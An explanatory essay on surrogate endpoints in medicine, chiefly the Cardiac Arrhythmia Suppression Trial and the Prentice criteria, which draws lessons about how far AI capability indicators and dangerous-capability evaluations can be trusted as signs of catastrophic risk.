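# Surrogate endpoints that failed in medicine, and what they warn about AI indicators

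## Surrogate endpoints, mechanism arguments and AI indicators

In several large clinical trials, a drug improved a measurable sign of disease as intended, but patients who took it died at a higher rate than those who did not. Doctors had trusted the sign because it was correlated with the disease and because there was a biological reason to expect that correcting it would save lives.

The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose investigators reported in 1989 that heart-attack survivors taking drugs for irregular heartbeats had died about two and a half times as often as those taking a placebo. AI researchers have a related problem when they measure systems for signs of danger. Some of the dangers have never occurred, so the case for trusting their signs rests entirely on an argument about cause and effect.

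### Outcomes and the measures that stand in for them

The true outcome is the event that matters in itself. In medicine that means death, a stroke, pain or the loss of the ability to walk; elsewhere it can mean a catastrophe of any kind. Other names are in use. Statisticians tend to write "true endpoint", while Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, prefer "target outcome". American regulators say "clinical outcome", and their glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), ties the phrase to how a person feels, functions or survives. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States; the NIH is the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research there.)

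A surrogate endpoint, or surrogate, is a measure that researchers use in place of the true outcome to judge whether an intervention works. For example, blood pressure is a surrogate for stroke, and tumour shrinkage is a surrogate for survival. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* notes that vaccine trials often use antibody levels in the blood as a surrogate for protection against the disease.

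Researchers accept such substitutes because true outcomes are often rare, slow or expensive to observe. In the arrhythmia trial, 22 of the 725 patients on placebo, or about 3 percent, died during an average of ten months. In a trial with only 100 patients per group, about three would have died on placebo and two on a drug that prevented a third of all deaths, a difference nobody could have distinguished from chance. A portable recorder, by contrast, can count irregular heartbeats in every patient within a day or so.

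Thomas Fleming, a statistician who has worked on surrogates for decades, described further cases in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). One involved gut bacteria that resist the antibiotic vancomycin and sometimes invade the blood. A trial with bloodstream infection as its endpoint would have needed more than 1,000 patients, so researchers were drawn to measuring whether a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut, which was quicker.

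Fleming also describes a study of gamma-interferon in children with chronic granulomatous disease, whose weak immune systems leave them prone to serious infections. Partly because the researchers were reluctant to give half the children three placebo injections a week, they planned to measure only how well the treated children's bodies killed bacteria. Doubts about that surrogate led them to run a twelve-month placebo-controlled trial after all. Early results showed a 70 percent reduction in serious infections but no change in bacterial killing. If the researchers had relied on the surrogate, they would have rejected a drug that worked. Surrogates can therefore make effective drugs look useless as well as make harmful drugs look effective, although the cases in which patients died have had more attention.

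Surrogate endpoints are common. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate between 2010 and 2012. Manyara and colleagues cite estimates that between 20 and 78 percent of trials use a surrogate as their main endpoint, depending on the field of medicine and the definition used. Much of this use is well founded. Many trials, with a range of drugs, have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure lowers the risk of stroke, so a company with a new blood-pressure drug can run a shorter trial in fewer people.

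### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A prognostic marker is a measure that predicts who will suffer the true outcome, whether or not changing the marker changes the risk. Yellow or brown tar stains on smokers' fingers are an example, since removing the stains would not lower the risk of death. In *Tobacco Stained Fingers and Its Association with Death and Hospital Admission*, John, Louis and colleagues (2015) followed 73 smokers with stained fingers from a Swiss hospital, along with 70 smokers with clean fingers, for a median of five and a half years. In the stained group 43 died, compared with 26 in the clean group.

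John and colleagues expressed the difference as a hazard ratio of 1.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.0 to 2.7. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups suffer an event during follow-up, so 1 means no difference and 2 means twice the rate. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95 percent of the time if the study were repeated many times. If the interval contains 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

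Tobacco stains on smokers' hands can help a doctor predict which of them are likely to die soon, but scrubbing the stains off would not save anyone. The smokers with stains had smoked more over their lives, were about twice as likely to drink harmfully and had more cancer. Once John and colleagues adjusted for these differences, and for age, sex and diabetes, the hazard ratio for death fell to 0.8, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.4. With only 143 patients, the result can't rule out a modest link in either direction, but it gives no sign that the stains are linked to death independently of smoking, drinking and cancer.

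Smokers with stains returned to hospital sooner, and here the link remained after the same adjustment, with a hazard ratio of 1.6. John and colleagues suspect that frailty, which they had not measured, explains it. Whatever the explanation, removing the stains would be very unlikely to prevent readmission. A marker can still predict an outcome after researchers have adjusted for everything they thought to record, even when treating the marker would not improve the outcome.

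The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys the view that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way is a means of changing the second. Smokers' stained fingers predict earlier death, but cleaning them would not help smokers live longer. How well a blood test or heart tracing predicts a patient's outcome does not show whether changing the test result would change that outcome.

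Fleming wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make", and his medical example is similar to the stained fingers. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much more likely to pass the virus to their babies. Fleming reported that giving the mother a drug late in pregnancy to raise her count does not affect transmission, because the count plays no part in how the virus passes to the child. The count is still a good prognostic marker, but according to *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials*, a marker is a surrogate only if the change that a treatment produces in it predicts the change in the health outcome. Ross Prentice set out formal criteria for a requirement of this kind in 1989.

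### What a randomized trial adds

A randomized trial assigns patients to the treatment or the comparison by chance, so at the start the groups differ only by luck. This deals with the difficulty that arose with the smokers. Researchers don't have to list and adjust for every way in which treated and untreated patients might differ, because neither the patients' habits nor their doctors' hunches influenced who got the drug.

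The simplest summary of such a trial is the relative risk, which is the share of the treated group that suffers the event divided by the share of the comparison group that does. In the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the arrhythmia trial, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent), a relative risk of 2.5. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so even its lower end meant a 60 percent higher risk of death on the drugs.

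A relative risk counts each patient as dead or alive at the end of the period. A hazard ratio also uses the time of each death, which makes it the better measure when some patients have been in a trial for years and others for weeks. When deaths are few and the groups have similar follow-up, the two numbers are usually close.

A limit of randomized trials is that they assign the drug by chance, but not the marker. A drug that lowers a marker will usually do other things in the body as well, and some of those may affect the true outcome by a bypass pathway, a route that does not run through the marker. The trial measures the drug's total effect on the outcome, but the change in the marker reflects only the part that runs through it. The FDA warns that for this reason even a surrogate shown to work in one setting can be misleading in another, and that some therapies with a good effect on such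 a surrogate have turned out to be useless or harmful.

### Mechanism arguments

A mechanism argument defends trust in a measure with a causal story linking the measure to the true outcome, and not with observed outcomes. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes the wider habit of mechanistic reasoning, in which people infer what a treatment will do for patients from what they believe they know about how the body works. For the arrhythmia drugs, the chain of inference was roughly this: the patient swallows the drug; the gut absorbs it; the blood carries it to the heart; it alters the electrical behaviour of the heart cells; the extra beats become fewer; and the patient is therefore less likely to die suddenly.

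Pharmacologists understood the early links well, and heart recordings confirmed that the drugs reduced the extra beats. Only the last link was in doubt, and doctors had a correlation and a plausible story for it. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and then a deputy director of the NIH, set out the reasoning in the NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018): extra beats mean a higher risk of sudden death, the drugs suppress extra beats, so the drugs should lower the risk. Lauer admits that this sounds reasonable. The mistake is the same as in the stained-fingers example, but it is much harder to notice because extra heartbeats look more like a cause of death than stained fingers do.

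A long chain of reasoning is less reliable than it seems. If an argument has five links and each has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five hold only 59 percent of the time. Even 59 percent is too high, because it covers only the links that somebody thought to include. Howick and colleagues conclude that the arrhythmia drugs set off a further, harmful mechanism that the reasoning had left out, and checking the listed links more carefully would not have revealed it. A randomized trial avoids this problem because researchers don't need to know how a treatment works in the body. They count who received what and who died.

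Mechanism arguments still have value, and one of the three critics, Jeffrey Aronson, has also defended them. In *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions*, Aronson, Auker‐Howlett and colleagues (2020) argue that medicine should weigh evidence about mechanisms alongside evidence from trials. They point out that a correlation alone may come from chance, bias or some third factor, and that a mechanism distinguishes causal correlations from the rest. In a fast epidemic, good trials may also come too late to guide treatment.

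Aronson and colleagues give the example of mycophenolic acid, which some doctors gave to patients with MERS because it stopped the coronavirus from multiplying in laboratory cells. But the drug also suppresses the immune system, as pharmacologists already knew, and infected marmosets that received it died more often. Aronson and colleagues blame the doctors' reasoning for considering only one of the drug's two important mechanisms. For a mechanism argument to be strong, they think researchers should ideally have shown each step in several kinds of tissue and several species. Researchers should also have strengthened and blocked each step and seen the result change each time, all at doses that could occur in a living patient. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* similarly distinguishes evidence of a mechanism from a psychologically compelling story about one.

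Both sides accept that relying on an incomplete account of a mechanism can kill patients, but they disagree about how often anyone can know that an account is complete enough.

American drug regulators accept arguments from mechanism provisionally. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes a "validated" surrogate, which has a clear mechanistic rationale and strong clinical data, from a "reasonably likely" one, which has a strong rationale from mechanism, population studies or both, but too little clinical data to be validated. It calls measures still under evaluation "candidates". A drug for a serious disease can receive accelerated approval on the basis of a reasonably likely surrogate, which lets it reach patients earlier. The regulator has then required the company to run further trials to check whether patients get the expected benefit.

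### AI indicators

An AI indicator is a measurement of an AI system, or of its development, that people treat as a sign of a capability or a risk. One of the simplest is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates for each leading AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the agent should succeed half the time. For example, an agent with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take an expert two hours. METR calculates the figure from the agents' performance on more than a hundred software tasks.

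In the second example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that has named capability levels at which its models, without safeguards, might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The developer promises to run "early warning evaluations" on its strongest models. Each set of tests has an alert threshold, which is supposed to flag that a model may reach one of those levels before the next round of testing.

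Both indicators measure what a model can do, and later experience can show whether they measured it well. Inferring harm from them takes a further step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, treats test results as most useful for showing that a capability exists, and as a poor guide to how likely anyone is to use it or how bad the consequences would be. For some harms, analysts can run a risk model on past years and compare its predictions with databases of AI incidents, although sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did and often omit which of the AI system's capabilities played a part.

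There is no past experience or theory to consult for the gravest harms from AI. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), many of the possible harms from the most advanced AI have neither happened nor been seriously imagined, whereas in finance and public health, past experience or theory reveals at least part of what can go wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the settings in which people use these systems change quickly, so the little experience there is goes out of date. Insurers face a similar difficulty with terrorism, and *Dark Speculation* cites an American law that requires them to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened.

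Only a mechanism argument can support an indicator of such a harm. Suppose a test shows that a model gives expert help with one stage of making a biological weapon. Treating the score as a sign of catastrophe means assuming that someone who wants to cause one obtains the model, follows its advice correctly, manages all the other stages, escapes notice and releases something that spreads. Each assumption may be sensible, as the assumptions about the arrhythmia drugs were. Researchers can test some of them separately. They can only argue about the last one, and there will be no equivalent of the confirmatory trial that regulators require from drug companies, because the result would be the catastrophe itself.

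How much to trust a mechanism argument like that may depend on whether people use the indicator only as a warning or also to judge whether a safety measure has worked. This is hard to settle from AI alone, because the outcomes are missing. In medicine, people have repeatedly acted on mechanism arguments for years and then measured the effect on deaths.

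## Antiarrhythmic drugs and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, to 1992

In the 1980s, between 8 and 15 percent of Americans who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. According to NIH's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the public record of the trial, about half of those deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that arrhythmias, or disturbances of the heart's rhythm, had caused them. Heart recordings seemed to show which patients were in danger, and by the mid-1980s companies had drugs that could make many of those recordings look nearly normal.

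### The arrhythmia suppression hypothesis

In a heart attack, or myocardial infarction, part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply, and the muscle that dies turns into scar. Damaged tissue in and around the scar can produce extra beats, which start in the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) before the normal signal arrives. Healthy people also have extra beats, usually without noticing. Cardiologists feared that an extra beat in a scarred heart could set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping and the patient dies within minutes unless an electric shock restores the rhythm. If so, a drug that suppressed the extra beats would remove the trigger.

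The last link, from fibrillation to death, was not in dispute, and doctors could interrupt it by shocking the heart back into rhythm. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, pointed to the results that ambulance crews and implanted defibrillators had achieved this way.

Good evidence also supported the first link, from scar to extra beats. *The influence of location and extent of myocardial infarction* reported more frequent extra beats in patients whose heart attacks had destroyed more muscle. But those patients were also more likely to die, so a large scar might cause both the extra beats and the deaths. In that case, suppressing the beats would not prevent the deaths.

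Cardiologists knew of this objection and tried to meet it by adjusting for damage to the heart. *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?* reported that the 26 percent of patients with ten or more extra beats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as the rest. Patients whose extra beats came in pairs or runs were 3.2 times as likely to die as patients without pairs or runs. Frequent or repetitive beats still predicted death after the researchers adjusted for other risk factors, including how weakly the heart pumped. *Sudden death in the year following myocardial infarction* (1977) described 45 patients with weak hearts, of whom 26 had complicated arrhythmias. All eight sudden deaths in the study occurred among those 26.

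Mukharji, Rude and colleagues followed 533 heart attack patients in *Risk factors for sudden death after acute myocardial infarction*. Of those with both frequent extra heartbeats and a weak left ventricle, 18 percent died suddenly, 11 times the rate among patients with neither. When the researchers reclassified 280 survivors six months after their heart attacks, neither sign predicted sudden death any longer. But only about four of the 280 later died suddenly, too few to show whether the risk had faded.

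The evidence linking extra heartbeats to sudden death looked strong by the time the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), which funds heart research at the NIH, began planning a trial. The record of NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)* describes extra beats as an independent contributor to sudden death, apparently not just a sign of severe heart muscle damage. All of this evidence came from observing patients. It supported using extra beats as a prognostic marker, but nobody had shown that suppressing them prevented fibrillation.

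Beta-blockers were the only antiarrhythmic drugs that had reduced deaths after a heart attack in trials, and they act on the heart in several ways besides steadying its rhythm. No trial of any other antiarrhythmic drug had significantly reduced deaths, and some had not shown even a trend towards fewer deaths. In one trial, aprindine clearly reduced arrhythmias, but 12 patients on the drug and 16 on placebo died within a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* cites a 1983 systematic review that found no evidence of fewer deaths. It adds that companies had, for commercial reasons, never reported some trials whose results suggested that the drugs were lethal.

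Supporters of the hypothesis had reasonable answers to the published results. Most of the trials were small, and researchers had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. The drugs may have been weak or the doses wrong, and side effects may have led patients to stop taking them. A fair test needed better drugs and patients whose extra beats those drugs could suppress.

### How the new drugs worked and who took them

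Each heartbeat is an electrical wave that passes from cell to cell. A heart-muscle cell fires when sodium channels, which are pores in its membrane, open and let charged sodium atoms rush in. The current sets off the neighbouring cells. Encainide and flecainide block these channels. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that flecainide makes the cells fire less sharply, slows the wave and lengthens the time before the tissue can fire again. This makes it harder for an irritable patch of muscle to start its own beat.

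Flecainide also weakens the heart's contraction, which matters in patients whose hearts already pump poorly. It unbinds slowly from the channels it blocks. *The Slower, the Better*, a single-patient case report, explains that the blockade therefore strengthens as the heart beats faster.

Flecainide reached American pharmacies in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms. The companies marketed them vigorously, and Maloney wrote that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs would worsen arrhythmias. Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade publication, later reported from documents released by a congressional subcommittee that an FDA medical officer had called a promotional brochure for encainide "totally unbalanced and unacceptable" before the 1987 launch. The manufacturer, Bristol-Myers,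 added a new first page, otherwise changed little in the campaign, and went ahead with it. FDA staff had told the company that enforcement was unlikely.

By April 1989, according to the manufacturers, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs. Some had dangerous arrhythmias, and others had rhythm disturbances that began in the upper chambers of the heart. Many took the drugs for extra beats that posed no immediate danger, although Maloney noted that no data supported routinely treating frequent extra beats with drugs.

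### The pilot study and the objection to placebo

The NHLBI started its pilot study in 1982. Investigators gave 500 heart-attack survivors one of four drugs (encainide, flecainide, moricizine or imipramine) or a placebo and followed them for a year. They wanted to know whether they could recruit such patients, adjust doses using portable heart recorders, and keep people on treatment. The study was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected survival.

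The pilot succeeded on its own terms. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) reports that encainide, flecainide and moricizine all suppressed extra beats better than placebo, and that more than 70 percent of the patients who began the follow-up phase on one of these drugs were still taking it at the end. Patients on encainide and flecainide had fewer adverse effects than patients on placebo. The investigators dropped imipramine.

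The placebo group also showed the danger of judging drugs without a comparison. Within a year, 19 percent of these patients had died, developed heart failure or suffered a worse arrhythmia. If they had been taking a drug, a doctor could have blamed it for any of these outcomes. Their extra beats also became less frequent over the year, and a doctor would probably have credited the drug with that improvement.

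Some doctors thought that giving placebo in a full-scale trial would be unethical. Van De Graaff (2009), in *Assumptions and the CAST Trial*, recalls that prominent cardiologists were "aghast" at the idea of withholding an established treatment and called it malpractice. This account is second-hand, since Van De Graaff, a cardiologist, learned of the trial from medical-school professors in 1989, and the article also gets the trial's dates wrong. But a doctor who was sure that extra beats killed, and who had a drug that removed them, would see a placebo as leaving the patient in danger. Nobody had yet tested whether removing the extra beats prevented deaths.

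### How the trial worked

Recruitment for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in June 1987. Twenty-seven clinical centres planned to randomize 4,400 patients. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* lists the entry rules. Patients had to have survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and have at least six extra ventricular beats an hour, with few or no symptoms. If the heart attack was more than 90 days old, they also needed an ejection fraction below 40 percent. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out, and in a healthy heart it is usually above 50 percent. The investigators excluded people who had long runs of fast ventricular beats or whose arrhythmias made them faint or nearly faint.

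Before randomization, each patient went through a run-in period in which doctors openly gave one or more of the drugs, adjusted the dose and checked the effect with a recorder. For a patient to continue, the drugs had to eliminate at least 80 percent of the extra beats, or 90 percent of any short runs of them. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in and 1,727 (75 percent) had been randomized. Half then received the drug that had suppressed their extra beats and half received a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

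This design favoured the hypothesis that suppressing extra beats saves lives. If that were true, the benefit should be greatest in people whose extra beats a drug was known to suppress, and the investigators randomized only those people. Patients who reacted badly to the drugs, or died while doctors were still adjusting the dose, never entered the comparison with placebo, so it excluded any harm the drugs did in the first days of treatment.

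The run-in also separated healthier patients from sicker ones. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) compared 318 patients who survived the run-in but were not randomized with 942 who went on to receive placebo. Of those not randomized, 8.5 percent died or needed resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, compared with 4 percent of the placebo group, though the two groups had differed from the start. Ordinary practice could have misled doctors in the same way. Patients whose extra beats respond to a drug may be healthier to begin with, and so live longer than patients whose beats do not respond, even if the drug does nothing for them.

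Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, noted that the placebo group had an unusually low rate of death from arrhythmia, about the same as earlier trials had recorded in heart attack survivors with no ventricular arrhythmia. Selecting patients at such low risk could have hidden a benefit, but it could not have made a helpful drug appear to increase deaths.

### Deaths on encainide and flecainide

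On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results. After an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest (4.5 percent), compared with 9 of the 725 on placebo (1.2 percent). The *Preliminary report* gives a relative risk of 3.6 (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5). The investigators stopped both drugs that month.

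The relative risk of death from any cause was 2.5. Fifty-six patients (7.67 percent) died on the drugs and 22 (3.03 percent) on placebo, an excess of 4.64 percentage points. That is about one extra death for every 22 patients who took one of these drugs for an average of ten months, with a 95 percent interval from roughly one in 14 to one in 43.

The final results were similar to the earlier ones. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research for doctors, reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmias caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo, mostly through a new heart attack that left the heart unable to pump enough blood. Deaths from causes outside the heart were rare in both groups.

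Encainide and flecainide both appear to have been harmful. Of the 432 patients on encainide, 44 died, compared with 19 on the matching placebo, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Bristol-Myers to Stop Selling Heart Medicine* (1991). Subtracting these from the totals leaves 19 deaths among 323 patients on flecainide and 7 among 318 on its placebo.

Doctors treating these patients would have had little warning. Fainting, heart failure and nonfatal rhythm disturbances were about as common on the drugs as on placebo. A patient could have a much improved recording, feel no worse and then die suddenly, as heart-attack survivors sometimes do anyway. Pratt and Moye noted that the companies' earlier records showed no sign of this hazard in more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs. The CAST investigators detected it with only about 700 patients on the drugs because they could compare them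 with a similar group on placebo.

The NHLBI announced the results to the press before a paper was available to doctors. Patients telephoned their doctors, who often knew only what the newspapers had printed. Maloney described the anger this caused, but also the officials' reasoning that informing doctors first would have taken several months, during which more patients might have died. The FDA restricted both drugs to life-threatening arrhythmias. Bristol-Myers took encainide off general sale in September 1991. Flecainide remains in use for other rhythm disorders, mainly in people without serious heart damage.

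### Moricizine and CAST-II

In April 1989 the results for the third drug, moricizine, were still inconclusive. Only 272 patients had entered that part of the trial, and deaths on the drug and on placebo did not differ significantly. The investigators carried on with moricizine alone and called the new phase CAST-II.

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators also changed the rules. To find patients with more to gain, they recruited people 4 to 90 days after a heart attack who had an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less, and admitted some with more serious arrhythmias. Doctors could use higher doses. The most important change was to the run-in. Some patients now received a placebo from the first day, and nobody knew which patients they were, so the comparison would include early deaths.

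The investigators stopped CAST-II in August 1991 because more patients were dying of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine than without it. A later analysis of 3,840 CAST patients found that while doctors were adjusting doses, 1.6 percent of patients on an active drug died of an arrhythmia, compared with 0.5 percent on placebo. The original trial's run-in would have kept such deaths out of its results.

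Patients who survived the early weeks did not benefit from moricizine afterwards. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia among patients on moricizine in the long-term phase and 42 among those on placebo. The p value was 0.40, which means that if moricizine had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 40 percent of the time. The long-term phase therefore doesn't show that moricizine was harmful over months, but the investigators thought it was unlikely to prove lifesaving.

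After the moricizine result, the hypothesis had failed for all three drugs, which the NHLBI had chosen because they suppressed extra beats well. The trials do not prove that extra beats are harmless, because all three drugs block sodium channels and a treatment that removed the beats another way might have affected survival differently.

### Why the drugs killed patients

Proarrhythmia is a rhythm disturbance that an antiarrhythmic drug causes or makes worse. Doctors knew before CAST that encainide and flecainide could have this effect, but they thought the risk was low in patients like those in the trial. Pratt and Moye pointed out that the excess deaths continued throughout the ten months, which did not fit the usual understanding of proarrhythmia. In their report on the final count, the investigators called the mechanism unknown.

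The leading explanation is re-entry, which can happen when the electrical wave slows down. Normally the wave crosses the ventricles once and dies out, because the tissue behind it needs a moment to recover before it can fire again. If the wave is blocked in one direction and travels slowly around by another route, it may return to its starting point after the tissue there has recovered and make it fire again. The wave can then keep circling, and it may break up into fibrillation.

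Ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply, makes re-entry more likely. Ischaemic muscle has fewer working sodium channels, so the electrical signal already travels through it slowly. Flecainide blocks some of the remaining channels. According to Karakasis and colleagues, the signal may then slow so much that it fails in some places and circles back in others. Patients in CAST were especially vulnerable to this because more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. On this account, patients died from episodes of ischaemia that they would have survived without the drug. The drug reduced the extra beats, but it also affected survival in a way that did not depend on those beats and that the recordings did not show.

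Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, tested this idea with the trial's own data. They counted the first event in each patient, whether sudden death or cardiac arrest, a non-fatal heart attack, or new or worsening chest pain. There were almost as many events on placebo (129) as on the drugs (131), but 55 of the events on the drugs (42 percent) were fatal, compared with 17 (13 percent) on placebo. The events also followed the daily pattern that doctors expect of ischaemia. Greenberg and colleagues concluded that the drugs had probably made survivable episodes fatal. However, they had to assume that ischaemia caused these events, and they proposed the explanation only after the results were known.

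A comparison between two kinds of heart attack also supports this explanation. Some heart attacks leave a mark called a Q wave on the heart tracing. Those that don't tend to spare more living muscle, which can become short of blood again. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the risk of death on encainide or flecainide was 8.7 times the risk on placebo after a heart attack without a Q wave, and 1.7 times after one with a Q wave. Scar alone would not obviously explain this difference. The figures come from few deaths, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

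*Proarrhythmic response to sodium channel blockade* (1991) used a theoretical model to argue that the drugs' benefit and harm have the same source. After each electrical wave passes, there is a short period, the vulnerable window, when an extra beat can spread in only one direction and so start re-entry. In the model, blocking sodium channels suppressed extra beats but also lengthened this window, so each remaining extra beat would be more likely to start re-entry.

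One finding from CAST fits this prediction. Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991), in *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, examined the patients' heart recordings. Among patients on the drugs, those with more frequent extra beats, the marker that had inspired the trial, were more likely to die or have a cardiac arrest. The study found no such relation among patients on placebo, though with only 26 events in that group it could have missed a modest one.

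If the model is right, adjusting the dose until the recording improved may have made matters worse, because the doses that removed the most beats would also have widened the window most. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* (Tamargo, Le Heuzey and Mabo, 2015) says that flecainide's good and bad effects both rise steeply with the dose, which leaves little room for error.

Experiments partly support the account but don't settle it. Packer, Munger and colleagues (1997), in *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, reviewed studies in living animals that had recovered from heart attacks. Flecainide consistently made arrhythmias easier to provoke, but these were relatively stable, unlike the ones that kill within minutes. Researchers had offered several explanations, including slowed conduction in ischaemic tissue.

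More recent studies of patients point the same way. Karakasis and colleagues describe patients at Emory University in Atlanta. Among those with narrowed coronary arteries, patients on flecainide or a similar drug had worse event-free survival than patients on sotalol, another antiarrhythmic drug (hazard ratio 3.8). Patients with milder coronary disease and no history of fast ventricular rhythms showed no increase in deaths. But doctors had chosen each patient's drug, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

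The ischaemia account is plausible and several kinds of evidence support it, but it probably does not explain every death. The drugs' weakening effect on the heart muscle may have harmed the patients who died when a new heart attack left the circulation failing. The account is also an argument from mechanism, assembled after the deaths from facts about sodium channels that pharmacologists had largely known beforehand. The evidence that the drugs killed people comes from the randomized comparison and is much stronger than the evidence about how they did so.

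### Estimates of the total number of deaths

Popular accounts often give very high death tolls. In *Deadly medicine* (1995), the journalist Thomas Moore put the number killed by antiarrhythmic drugs at more than 50,000 in two years. *Testing Treatments* states that at their peak the drugs killed more Americans every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. That would be more than about 47,000 deaths a year, nearly twice Moore's yearly figure.

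A simple estimate applies the excess death rate in CAST to everyone who took the drugs. For 200,000 users, one extra death per 22 people gives about 9,000 deaths in ten months, or 11,000 a year. This assumes that all the users were like the trial's patients, who had survived heart attacks and often had weak hearts and poor blood supply. Many users had different conditions, and for some of them the risk was probably much lower. Even with this generous assumption, the result over two years is less than half of Moore's total of 50,000. For the total to be that high, older antiarrhythmic drugs, which CAST did not test, would have to account for many of the deaths.

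Pink Sheet reported that Ted Weiss, the subcommittee's chairman, cited a much lower estimate at a congressional hearing in 1991, of up to 3,000 deaths among patients whose arrhythmias had not been life-threatening. The figure came from an informal survey of cardiologists. Individual doctors could not estimate it reliably because they could not tell which of their patients would have died without the drug.

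In *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide* (1997), Anderson, Pratt and colleagues checked Moore's claim against national statistics. They fitted a straight line to the yearly death rate from coronary disease between 1982 and 1991 and looked for a rise above it while sales of the new drugs were high. The rate fell from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988 and 103 in 1990, without departing from the line. They concluded that the data easily ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

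This is good evidence against a huge surge in deaths, but the method has two weaknesses. First, it could easily miss a smaller increase. In a country of about 245 million people, 3,000 extra deaths a year would raise the death rate by only 1.2 per 100,000, at a time when it was falling by four or five per 100,000 each year. Second, the method detects only changes. Total sales of drugs of this general type fell slightly while encainide and flecainide were becoming more widely used, which suggests that doctors were largely switching patients from older drugs. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, the switch would not change the death rate, and the method would miss a steady number of deaths caused by the whole class.

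A death toll in the low thousands for encainide and flecainide is consistent with both the trial and the national figures, but nobody has measured it. The only reliable count covers the patients in CAST. Of the 755 patients on the two drugs, 63 died during the trial, compared with about 26 if they had died at the same rate as those on placebo.

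## The Prentice criteria of 1989

In the late 1980s medical researchers used the word "surrogate" loosely, for almost any measure that replaced another. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), Ross Prentice, a statistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, proposed a much narrower meaning and gave conditions that researchers could check against data. The paper appeared that April, the month the CAST investigators stopped encainide and flecainide. Prentice had last revised it in October 1988, so he was not responding to the deaths in that trial, but the paper explains how a drug can correct a surrogate without helping patients.

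### Correlation and a biological reason

Prentice began with the definitions of a surrogate in three papers published alongside his, on cancer, heart disease and eye disease. Ellenberg and Hamilton, writing about cancer, wanted a measure that was easier to obtain than the true outcome and well enough correlated with it. They said researchers usually propose a surrogate for biological reasons, and thought that when those reasons were not compelling, the justification had to rest on the correlation. Wittes, Lakatos and Probstfield, writing about heart disease, wanted a clear statistical relationship and biological relevance. Hillis and Seigel, writing about eye disease, asked only that the measure relate "in some way" to the variable of interest. They added, however, that using eye pressure as a surrogate for blindness in glaucoma depends on accepted assumptions about how pressure causes the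 disease.

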